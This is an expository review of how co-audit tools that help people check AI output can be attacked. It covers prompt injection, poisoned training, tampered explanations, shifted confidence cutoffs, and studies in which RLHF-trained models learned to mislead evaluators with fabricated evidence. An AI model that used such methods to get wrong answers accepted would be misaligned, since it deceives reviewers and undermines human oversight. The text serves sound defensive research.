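# Attacks on the tools that help people check AI output

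## What co-audit is and how it can be attacked

People now use large language models to write code, fill in spreadsheets and summarise documents. Vendors often warn that the output may contain mistakes and that users should check it, but checking is slow and gets harder as the output gets longer. Co-audit tools are software meant to help people check a particular piece of AI output by showing something beside it, such as an explanation, a confidence score, a highlight, a summary or a citation. An attacker who wants a bad output to be accepted can use this extra material to mislead the person relying on it.

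The term "co-audit" comes from *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), which defines an audit as a person's systematic review of an AI response, and a co-audit as any such review done with the help of a tool. The tool may use AI or be an ordinary program, and it need not be as rigorous as formal verification, which proves programs correct.

The *reviewer* is the person who decides whether to accept the output, such as an analyst who has asked for a column of initials. A *checking aid* is anything the tool shows her besides the output, such as a sentence describing how the column works. An *adversary* is anyone who deliberately shapes the output or a checking aid so that she makes the wrong decision, such as a supplier who plants text in an invoice for her AI assistant to read.

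### The prompt-response-audit cycle

Gordon and colleagues describe work with an AI assistant as a loop. The user starts with an intent and writes a prompt. The model responds, sometimes after calling other tools. The user then audits the response by comparing it with her intent. If she is satisfied, the loop ends. If she finds a mistake, she repairs it herself or tries again with a new prompt. She may also realise that she asked for the wrong thing and change her intent.

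In this scheme, a mistake is any part of the response that does not match the intent, so even a true statement can be a mistake. The revised workshop version of *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that is asked for the capital of Eritrea and answers with the capital of Egypt.

Co-audit is any tool support the user has during the audit step. An early example is ChatProtect, a chat program that samples several completions from the model and tests whether they disagree, on the theory that invented facts tend to vary between attempts. The user can then inspect individual sentences to see what the check did.

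An adversary needs the reviewer to accept an AI response that she should have rejected. This mistake is called *overreliance*. For example, a clerk might paste in a total that the model added up wrongly.

Gordon and colleagues observe, in a different context, that a person who checks a colleague's summary can ask whether the author means well and what kind of slip or slant to expect. AI errors, they write, have no motive behind them, so the reviewer has no such guide. When an adversary has shaped the response, there is a motive again, but the reviewer may not know it. The adversary can also place an error exactly where the checking aid does not cover, whereas accidental errors can fall anywhere.

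### Two tools for spreadsheets

*COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes an Excel add-in for people who cannot or do not want to read code. In its worked example, a user has a table of eleven people with first, middle and last names and asks for a column of initials. A model writes a line of Python that joins the first letters of the three name columns. The user never sees the Python, and the top few rows look right.

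ColDeco then opens a side pane with an English description of the new column and, below it, a few summary rows, one from each group of rows that the code treats alike. Here there are two groups, nine rows with initials and two with a blank. Both blank rows lack a middle name, which is a strong hint about the cause. To find the cause, the user can expand the column into helper columns. ColDeco splits an expression of the form (e1 + e2) + e3 into e1 + e2 and e3, puts the intermediate values into the sheet, and repeats the split when she asks. She can then see that the blank arises where the code tries to take the first letter of an empty cell.

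ColDeco groups rows by fixed rules. It tags a value if it is an error value, an empty string, "true" or a positive number, or if it comes from a column with at most three distinct text values. It does this for the intermediate values in each row as well as the final one, then puts rows with identical tags into one group.

Grounded abstraction matching, the other tool, addresses a different problem. Users do not know how to phrase a request so that the model does what they mean. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a journalist with a table of astronauts, their total hours in space, and a comma-separated list of each one's missions. She types "calculate average mission length". The model writes code that divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the prefix of Space Shuttle missions, occurs in the list. For astronauts who never flew on the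 Shuttle, the code divides by zero, and their cells come out blank.

Below the result, the journalist sees the code translated back into numbered English steps. One step calculates the column by dividing the hours by the count of "STS". She spots the faulty rule, edits the step to count commas and add one, and runs it again.

The blanks alerted her, but the same faulty rule also produces errors that nobody would notice at a glance. The astronaut Joseph Acaba has 3,307 hours over two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on Soyuz, so his average is 1,653.5. "STS" occurs once in his list, so the faulty code would give 3,307, which looks plausible.

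Liu and colleagues produce the steps by program analysis. Their software parses the Python, works out the type of each expression, and fills in a template for each operation. They also wanted the steps to work as commands, so they had the model regenerate code from them and compared its output with that of the original code. The outputs matched about 85% of the time, both on 126 benchmark queries and on 191 queries from participants in their user study. In the remaining 15% or so, a user can approve a set of steps, re-run them, and get a different result even without an attack. Liu and colleagues do not present the steps as an explanation of the model's output, although they found that the steps partly served as one. Gordon and colleagues count the tool as co-audit because the steps let users see when the model has misinterpreted their request.

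"Explanation" covers a wide range of techniques in this literature. The sense relevant to attacks is any account, shown to the reviewer, of how an output came about or why it is right, such as "The hours divided by the count of 'STS'". An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the output. ColDeco's descriptions and the numbered steps are faithful to the code more or less by construction, since a program derives them from it. Nothing similar ensures that a language model's written defence of its own answer is faithful. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) cites several studies that found model-written rationales to be unfaithful or wrong. Who can tamper with a checking aid depends a good deal on who or what writes it.

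### Algorithmic audit and benchmarks

Co-audit is easy to confuse with algorithmic audit and benchmark evaluation, which both assess a system as a whole. Gordon and colleagues first took their definition of algorithmic audit from Raji and colleagues, who describe it as a process that an organisation runs to check whether an AI system complies with the organisation's ethical standards. In the 2024 version, they switched to a definition by Metaxa and colleagues, which is querying an algorithm repeatedly to draw conclusions about its inner workings and effects. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gives a current example, a web prototype in which auditors probe a generative system over individual sessions and practitioners then review the findings of all completed audits on a dashboard. Benchmark evaluation scores a model on a suite of test problems.

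In co-audit, one person has to decide about one AI response. Gordon and colleagues define the boundary fairly strictly. They exclude CheckMate, a chat interface for testing how well models help people with proofs, because displaying mathematical notation legibly does not amount to a systematic review. They also exclude detectors of AI-written text, since co-audit begins with content already known to come from an AI.

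The difference matters for security because an adversary may need only one reviewer to approve one output. A tool can do well on every benchmark, pass an organisation-wide audit, and still fail on one doctored invoice. Likewise, a reviewer who catches a doctored invoice learns very little about how the system behaves on the rest.

### The warning in the 2023 paper

In a section on pitfalls, Gordon and colleagues note that co-audit may help people catch attacks, because a human looks at the output before it takes effect. They also call the co-audit experience itself "another possible point of attack" and outline two cases.

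In one scenario, attackers who understand what a co-audit tool can do tailor their attacks to its weaknesses. Under ColDeco's published rules, a wrong figure with the same tags as a right one lands in the same group, and the summary rows don't distinguish the two. Acaba's 3,307 hours would be such a figure, because it is positive, like the correct 1,653.5, and comes from a count that is also positive. An attacker who wanted inflated averages to pass would avoid blanks and aim for errors like this. The tool would still be working as designed, and a reviewer who read the column description could still find the faulty rule. This is an inference from how the tool works, as Ferdowsi and colleagues ran no adversarial test.

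The other case is a compromised tool. Gordon and colleagues describe a co-audit tool as a rich target for exploitation because it sees the user's information along with the AI-generated content. That is a worry about theft as much as about deception. They leave implicit a further danger to the reviewer's decision, which is that an adversary who controls the tool can make it approve any content they choose.

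This warning is a hypothesis from a workshop. Gordon and colleagues add in the later version that the participants were all Microsoft employees, some from product teams and some from research. The paper reports no attack. It calls for research into whether risks known from related fields also arise for co-audit, and into attacks specific to co-audit, along with defences. Huizinga, Gordon and Negreanu (2023) discussed the same ideas that month on *Abstracts*, a Microsoft podcast. Gordon expected an arms race in which attackers "engineer around the co-audit tools". He also said that users start to ignore warnings when there are too many and miss mistakes when there are too few. An adversary could presumably exploit either problem.

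Security organizations have since given the idea names. MITRE, a US non-profit, has an entry called *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The entry covers adversaries who use prompts to make parts of a response look trustworthy, such as links, suggested next steps, citations and the metadata of retrieved documents. OWASP, a software security foundation, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" in the 2026 edition of its risk list for AI agents, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces. These entries show that these organizations take such attacks seriously, but they contain no data on how often the attacks fool reviewers.

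### Who the adversaries are

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Attacks on co-audit nearly always aim to make the reviewer reach a wrong verdict, so the useful way to sort them is by the attacker's capabilities.

Fan and colleagues supply a compact notation. A task x goes into a model, which returns an answer ŷ and an explanation e. A person H sees both and makes a decision y_h:

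x → model → (ŷ, e) → H → y_h

In what they call an adversarial explanation attack, the adversary leaves the incorrect output ŷ unchanged and changes only how the explanation e is framed. If e stands for any checking aid, the same notation covers attacks in which an adversary may change ŷ, e, or both.

| Adversary | The output | The checking aid | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of content the AI reads | Yes, with planted instructions or false facts | Yes, if a language model writes the aid from that content | When one model writes the output and the aid |
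| Supplier of the model or tool | Yes, through training or the data used for it | Yes, through training, or by shipping a tampered tool | When one supplier provides model and tool |
| Operator who wants a decision accepted | Yes, by choosing the model and its instructions | Yes, by choosing how the system explains itself and what it shows | As a rule, since the operator configures both |
| Whoever can rewrite the display | Yes, if the output passes through the same software layer | Yes, by altering text on its way to the screen | When both pass through that layer |

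The author of content has, and needs, less access than any other attacker. In *indirect prompt injection*, he places instructions in something the AI system will read, and the system follows them instead of its user's. SC Media mentions that researchers used this method to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won the Nobel Prize. The author can do this without hacking anything, by getting the model to read a web page, an email or a document, sometimes with the instructions hidden from human readers. His influence over the checking aid depends on its design. If a language model writes the explanation, his text can steer that as well. ColDeco builds its descriptions from templates, so he controls almost nothing in them, except perhaps the column headings, which are copied verbatim.

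A supplier can attack at an earlier stage. Fan and colleagues list malicious fine-tuning (further training of a finished model to serve the attacker's ends) and poisoned training data. Either can change how a model argues and what evidence it offers. The supplier may itself be a victim if someone else tampered with the data first.

The operator is the organisation that runs the system and wants its decisions to stand, such as a lender that has to justify its model's refusal of an application to the applicant or a regulator. Fan and colleagues describe a clinical support tool with centrally configured prompt templates and explanation style, and consider how an outsider might tamper with them. Someone authorised to set those templates has the same power without breaking in, so the usual defences against intruders don't help.

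Finally, an attacker can alter the explanation at the display. In another of Fan and colleagues' scenarios, a financial assistant shows its explanations in a web page, and software between the model and the page intercepts and rewrites them. The model's own record would then show no sign of tampering. They assume all of these routes in their threat model, and their experiment tests how altered explanations affect the people who receive them.

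An adversary who controls only the checking aid cannot create a wrong answer and has to wait for one. Models err often enough on hard questions that this may not limit him much, but it means that some attacks begin with a genuine model error, and only the explanation is deceptive. He could also attack a correct output to get it rejected. An adversary who controls both the model and the aid can create the wrong answer himself. The design most exposed to him uses a single language model to answer and then check its own answer, which Gordon and colleagues advise against even when there is no attacker.

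### Honest errors and attacks on the output alone

Reviewers also make mistakes when there is no attack. Ferdowsi and colleagues gave 24 spreadsheet users four tasks each, with up to seven minutes per task, and asked whether the generated column was correct. Two of the four programs had a bug that affected a few rows. On one of these, a chain of conditions about the popularity of TV shows, six of the twelve people who had helper columns gave a wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the twelve who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to the time limit and to users having to expand the column four times to reach the values that mattered. Several participants said they did not understand the summary rows and went back to reading the table themselves.

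So when someone using a checking aid reaches a wrong verdict, that is not evidence that the aid was attacked or that it caused the error. Researchers studying attacks have to compare the manipulated aid with an unmanipulated one on the same kind of task, or they will count errors from ordinary confusion as successful attacks.

Attacks on the output alone are not attacks on co-audit. If an injected instruction makes a chatbot deny a historical fact and the user sees only the answer, there is no checking aid to attack. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) covers another such case, in which a program passes model output to other software without validating it and the output triggers, for instance, a script in somebody's browser. No reviewer is involved, and OWASP distinguishes this from overreliance. The ColDeco scenario with the inflated averages is a borderline case. The adversary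 changes only the output, but chooses the change based on what the aid will miss, so it is still an attack on the co-audit.

How many people an attack on a checking aid can affect also depends on how many use the aid. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) tallies how scientists who program said they check AI-written code. Running it was the most common method, at 52.8%, while 19.4% mentioned reading it and only 2.8% mentioned asking the AI to explain it. A misleading explanation would therefore rarely be seen by that group. By contrast, Ferdowsi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues built their tools for people who never see the code and can judge it only from the results and the checking aid.

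## Explanations that defend a wrong answer

The simplest attack on a checking aid is the adversarial explanation attack, in which the answer is already wrong and the adversary changes only the explanation for it. Fan and colleagues also assume that the adversary cannot change the question or the options the reviewer can choose from, and that the explanation must fit the context. The attack succeeds if the reviewer keeps trusting the wrong answer.

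Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a clerk that she can deduct a restaurant bill from her firm's tax. Its explanation might be vague, for example that the bill resembles other deductible expenses. The adversary could replace this with an explanation that quotes a tax ruling and a percentage. The answer would still be wrong, but the ruling may make her more likely to act on it.

### Four ways to frame an explanation

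Fan and colleagues write a framing as s = (r, v, c, p), where r is the reasoning mode, v the type of evidence, c the communication style and p the presentation format. Each component has a plain baseline and one or more alternatives.

| Dimension | Alternatives | Plain baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode (r) | What would have changed the answer; which features of the case counted; an analogy or example; step-by-step derivation; stated uncertainty; a change of viewpoint | A bare rationale |
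| Evidence type (v) | Citations and statistics; equations or a proof | An appeal to patterns the model has learned |
| Communication style (c) | Flattery; sympathy | Neutral |
| Presentation format (p) | Bullet points, bold type, tables or emoji | Ordinary prose |

Together they allow 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 combinations, although the researchers used equations and proofs only for questions in maths and logic. One explanation from their survey is about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. It opens with sympathy for anyone who finds human biology overwhelming, compares the epiglottis to a smart lid, cites a physiology textbook with its ISBN, and uses emoji throughout. Of these, a reader could check only the textbook reference, and would need the book to do so.

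### The trust miscalibration gap

To measure how well a framing works, Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap for a question q and a framing s:

ΔT(q, s) = E_u[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E_u[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

Here T(u, q, e) is the trust, from 1 to 7, that user u reports on question q after reading explanation e. The adversarial explanation is e_A, the benign one is e_B, and E_u is the average over users.

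Suppose the question is which savings account suits a customer. Three people see the right account with a benign explanation and rate their trust at 6, 5 and 4, an average of 5. Three others see the wrong account, defended with an impressive statistic, and give 5, 5 and 4, an average of 4.67. The gap is 4.67 − 5 = −0.33.

A positive gap means that people trusted the wrong answer more than the right one. A gap of zero is already bad, because it means they trusted both equally. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether anyone would have accepted the wrong answer, since it is zero whether everybody rates everything at 6 or at 2.

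### The experiment with 205 people

The questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Fan and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3.3, an answer to each question and told it to assume the answer was correct and defend it in two to five sentences. The answer was right in the benign condition and wrong in the adversarial one, and both conditions used the same explanation template. Smaller models then checked that each explanation followed its assigned framing and scored how convincing it was. The researchers discarded the least convincing explanations and any that contained hallucinations.

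Fan and colleagues recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw 40 questions in random order, 10 benign and 30 adversarial. For each question, they rated their trust from 1 to 7 and ticked a reason: the explanation was or wasn't convincing, they were confident in the answer regardless of the explanation, they did or didn't trust AI models, or something else. Fan and colleagues count being confident regardless of the explanation as reliance on prior knowledge.

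| Reason for the rating | Share of adversarial ratings | Mean trust, wrong answer | Mean trust, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

People cited the explanation about as often for right answers (64.5%) as for wrong ones, and when they did, they trusted both almost equally. Those who cited their own knowledge trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones. This gap came from higher trust in right answers. Their trust in wrong answers was 4.47, which is above the midpoint of the scale and almost the same as that of people who cited the explanation.

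### Which framings, questions and people

Citations and statistics earned more trust than a plain appeal to learned patterns in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone earned more than flattery or sympathy in most. Analogies and lists of decisive features helped in business, politics, law and maths, but made little difference in biology or physics. Visual emphasis helped only in maths and logic. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations are most persuasive when they look like expert communication.

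Their ranking of whole combinations supports this less than it seems to. The top two combinations pair citations with a neutral tone, with gaps of 0.91 and 0.86, but a neutral tone occurs in six of the ten most persuasive combinations and six of the ten least persuasive. Equations or proofs occur in five of the top ten and all of the bottom ten. Only the maths and logic questions could have explanations with equations or proofs, and they drew 826 adversarial and 162 benign ratings. Even if all of those ratings had involved an equation, the 42 combinations with equations would have averaged about 20 adversarial and 4 benign ratings each. Averages over so few ratings can easily end up at both extremes by chance.

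Difficulty had a large effect. On easy questions, people gave wrong answers 3.69 and right ones 4.98, so many evidently noticed that something was off. On hard questions the order reversed, and wrong answers scored 4.73, which was 0.20 more than right ones. (GPT-4o graded the difficulty, so "hard" is a model's estimate.)

Scores varied just as much by subject. Wrong answers scored higher than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56). They scored lower in politics and history (3.71 against 5.00), with similar drops in maths and in social science and law. Fan and colleagues suggest that an authoritative manner is more persuasive in fact-driven fields, while readers scrutinise explanations more in logical and interpretive ones. But history also relies on facts, so perhaps the participants knew more about it than about physiology.

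The answer to who was most vulnerable depends on the measure. Fan and colleagues mostly look at how far trust falls when the answer is wrong. By that measure, people aged 18 to 24 were the most vulnerable, because their trust fell by only 0.14. Trust fell by 0.19 to 0.26 among people without a bachelor's degree, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 among graduates. It fell most among the over-65s, by 1.07, but there were only five of them.

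An adversary cares more about how much people trust wrong answers, and this varied little with education. Average trust in wrong answers was between 4.34 and 4.54 at all five education levels, although graduates trusted right answers more. People aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers more than the youngest group did, at 4.75 against 4.49. Attitude to AI made a clearer difference. Trust in wrong answers averaged 3.65 among participants who strongly distrusted AI beforehand and 4.80 among those who somewhat trusted it. Most of these group comparisons treat every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 40, and this makes the differences look more certain than they are.

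Repeated exposure changed trust little. Average trust fell by 0.005 per question, or about 0.2 over the whole survey, and the previous question's condition had no measurable effect on the next rating. Fan and colleagues also report that trust in the next explanation fell after a run of detected attacks, from 4.1 after one detection to about 2.0 after ten in a row, and that runs of benign explanations restored it. But they count an attack as detected whenever someone gave a rating of 1 to 3. Someone who has just given ten low ratings in a row probably tends to give low ratings, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone learned from experience. The benign runs have the same problem. Only 10 of the 40 questions were benign, and the order was shuffled, so ten in a row would almost never occur. A "benign" run of that length must be largely a run of high ratings.

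### What the comparison isolates

The benign explanation in the formula has no framing strategy, but the experiment used the same templates in both conditions and varied whether the answer was right. The gap therefore measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones when both come with a polished explanation. This is useful to know, but it isn't the effect of an attack. Measuring that effect would require comparing how people respond to the same wrong answer with an ordinary explanation and with a shaped one. The best hint in these data that framing matters is probably the advantage of citations over the plain baseline.

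The difference between the ratings of 4.53 and 4.59 was not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that they are equal. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so a difference much above a fifth of a point is unlikely, and "nearly the same" is a fair description.

These ratings are a selected set, though, because they cover only the occasions when people said that the explanation had decided the matter, and people gave that reason after seeing the answer. Many people who spotted an error from their own knowledge will have chosen another reason. Across all ratings, regardless of the reason given, right answers scored 0.37 higher than wrong ones. Part of that difference comes from the mix of subjects. Maths, social science and law made up about a third of the adversarial ratings but only a fifth of the benign ones. The published subject averages imply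 that the difference would have been about 0.27 if both conditions had had the benign mix.

The survey also asked people only how much they trusted "the AI-generated explanation", and never had them accept or reject the answer. Someone who gives a 5 might act on the answer or might look it up first. Fan and colleagues treat high trust in a wrong answer as the behavioural equivalent of a successful attack, but they did not observe the behaviour. Three quarters of the answers in the survey were wrong, which could have made participants warier than a reviewer would be in practice. A reviewer would see far fewer wrong answers if an adversary tampered with an occasional explanation in an otherwise decent tool.

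### Explanations compared with no explanation

An earlier experiment separates the explanation from the answer more cleanly. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed news headlines or trivia statements to 1,192 people, having registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written to support the label.

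One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". It came with a deceptive label marking it as true and a deceptive explanation that the organisation would launch a national bus tour that included Raleigh.

A false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. With true headlines, the false label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the label's effect by a little over two fifths. Since both groups saw the same wrong label, this is much better evidence than Fan and colleagues have that the explanation itself misleads people. But it compares an explanation with no explanation, so it doesn't show what an adversary gains by improving an explanation that the tool would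 have shown anyway.

The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, is less well supported. Danry and colleagues did not preregister that comparison. They measured how far people moved their ratings, and anyone who already leans towards the truth has more room to move when misled than when correctly informed. Their materials also contain at least one error. A published example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, although the box is in fact orange. That example was a trivia item, whereas the figures above come from the headlines.

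The researchers also looked at whether each explanation was valid, meaning that it would establish the verdict if it were true. One explanation supported a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to use support for Donald Trump to expand by stating that Newsmax had backed Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true without Newsmax planning any expansion. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations produced 0.35 less belief than valid ones. People notice bad reasoning to some extent, so an adversary does better with a valid argument from a false premise than with true facts that don't quite support the conclusion.

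Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, ran a similar comparison on common-sense questions. They took 100 questions from two benchmarks, each with the accepted answer and one wrong alternative, and had GPT-4o write one rationale for and one against each answer. Five people then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one rationale or both. The ratings without a rationale came from an earlier study of the same questions.

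A supporting rationale raised ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one benchmark and 0.45 on the other, but lowered ratings of accepted answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues at length that an obvious thing is plausible, readers start to wonder whether it is obvious. On average, people still rated the accepted answers higher, but these shifts narrowed the gap from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the first benchmark and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second.

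The largest changes in ratings came from arguments against accepted answers. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was the bedroom. The rationale against this answer was that it was implausible because people in many households share their bedrooms. Such rationales lowered the ratings of accepted answers by 1.39 and 1.08 points. It may therefore be easier for an adversary to get a correct output rejected than to get a wrong one accepted. When people saw both rationales, the ratings of wrong answers changed by only +0.05 and −0.17 points, so the counterargument undid most of the effect of defending them. But showing both rationales also lowered the ratings of accepted answers by 0.75 and 0.65 points.

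This study involved no adversary, and its raters judged plausibility, which is less like a reviewer's job than judging whether an answer is correct. The ratings with and without rationales also came from different people. Still, a fluent paragraph shifted ratings by nearly half a point on everyday matters that the raters understood as well as anyone.

### Models trained on human approval

The closest thing to the missing comparison comes from research in which nobody set out to deceive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chat models. People rate model outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Anything that makes evaluators approve can raise the score, including a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

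Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In their reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on test cases of their own.

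| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. In all three settings, most evaluators made more errors after the training, though they were not making less effort. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

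Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only two options, so the wrong answer was the same both times and only the argument changed. The study measured people's paid judgements about which answer was right, and the effect was large, at about 24 percentage points. Fan and colleagues' design lacks this comparison.

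The evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the model's explanations. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence unrelated to its answer. After training, it argued consistently and invented better evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of its "statement and statistics", but the statistics were fabricated. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which misled even people who checked the passage.

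The programming task had no separate explanation, so the misleading output was the program itself. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but passed all three to five tests that an evaluator typically wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test.

None of this was an attack, which requires somebody who shapes the argument to mislead. The developers wanted correct answers, and the persuasiveness was a side effect of what they rewarded. Defenders therefore have no intruder or planted instruction to find. Whether there was an attacker makes little difference to the reviewer, who faces the same well-argued wrong answer. A dishonest supplier could also deliberately train a model this way.

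Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the reading task and found that training had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. When a model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing. When they reran the setting with general chat preferences, using full stories and a newer model among other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

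The original researchers reply in the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that such truncation is common outside the largest laboratories. They add that hiding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long text. Both points are fair for some training runs. But their paper doesn't describe these choices and presents the set-up as standard practice, and the effect disappeared in the one setting that Chandna and colleagues reran. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the risk is plausible but the reported effect is probably inflated, which seems right for ordinary training.

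The dispute matters less for attacks, because an adversary who wants people to accept wrong answers has no reason to care whether the training was realistic. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and their findings don't cast doubt on how the study's evaluators behaved. With the passage in front of them, those evaluators accepted the same wrong answers far more often when the argument came from the trained model.

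### Prior knowledge as a protection

Knowing something about the subject helps people somewhat in judging these answers. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, participants who relied on their own knowledge told right answers from wrong ones much better than the other participants did, and people did far better on easy questions than on hard ones. In Palta and colleagues' study, common sense led people to favor the accepted answers overall, even when GPT-4o argued for the alternatives.

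The protection is weaker than it looks from the 1.29-point difference. The experiment didn't test what participants knew. They ticked a box to say they were confident in the answer, and confident people can be wrong. They ticked it for 24.6% of the right answers and 19.9% of the wrong ones, so nearly a fifth of the adversarial ratings came from people who thought they could judge for themselves, and these people still rated their trust in the wrong answers at 4.47. People who agreed with the answer shown may also have been the most likely to tick the box, which would inflate trust in this group whether or not the answer was right.

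Danry and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge of each headline's topic. When the AI gave honest labels, those who claimed more knowledge judged the headlines more accurately. When it gave deceptive labels, claimed knowledge made no difference. When it also gave deceptive explanations, people who claimed more knowledge believed the false headlines somewhat more, by 0.18 of a point for each standard deviation of claimed knowledge. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence and call for a repeat with an objective test of knowledge. Reasoning ability, measured by a short test of whether people resist their first intuition, did not significantly change how much the deceptive feedback moved them.

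Real expertise might help more than claimed knowledge, but these experiments barely tested it. Wen and colleagues' programmers were experienced in Python and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs under a ten-minute limit. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or lawyers with professional responsibilities might respond differently from their participants, in either direction. Some older evidence, discussed later, addresses how experts fare with misleading explanations of a classifier, as opposed to a language model's prose.

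The larger problem for co-audit tools is that people often use them because they lack the relevant knowledge. ColDeco's users, for example, cannot read the code they are approving. A reviewer who already knows the answer has little need for an explanation, and an adversary who can choose when to attack will wait for a question whose answer the reviewer doesn't know.

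## Confidence scores and highlights

A reviewer with forty figures to approve will probably not check them all. A confidence score estimates how likely each figure is to be right, and a highlight marks the ones with low scores so that she can spend her time on those. Explanations mislead people most when the people don't know the answer, but a falsely high score can hide even an error that the reviewer would have recognised at a glance, because she never looks at that figure.

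### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. A tool can display the chosen token's probability with almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed it.

The drawback of using a token's probability as a confidence score is that it measures how predictable the token is, not whether it is right. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model naming a new variable. The model has many good names to choose from, so each has a low probability, and the one it picks looks doubtful. A wrong token can also score highly if it is what usually comes next.

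A tool can instead ask the model how sure it is and show the reply, such as "B, 80%". This works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. But the reply is also generated text, so anything that influences the model's writing can influence the number.

Another option is a separate predictor, such as the "edit model" Vasconcelos and colleagues built for code. They gave AI-written code to nine programmers, with six working on each task, and asked them to fix it. Each token's score was the fraction of programmers who changed or deleted it, so a token that four out of six changed scored 0.67. A commercial version could learn from logs of what programmers do with suggested code.

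The tool needs a cutoff to turn scores into highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted tokens that at least four of the six programmers had changed, which came to 203 characters over three tasks. For token probabilities, they chose a cutoff of 0.694 because it highlighted a similar amount, 205 characters. The number is otherwise arbitrary. A token at 0.69 gets a highlight and one at 0.70 doesn't, although the two scores mean practically the same thing. An adversary only needs to move a score across the cutoff to add or remove a highlight.

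### Calibration

Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right. Of all the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

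ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a tool scores 100 figures. It gives 60 of them a confidence score of 0.9, and 54 of those (90%) are right, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.6, but only 16 of those (40%) are right, so the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the figures, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

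*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) measured how closely the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, matched its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the two, was 0.05 on yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, 0.13 on judging whether film reviews were positive, and 0.14 on sorting news by topic.

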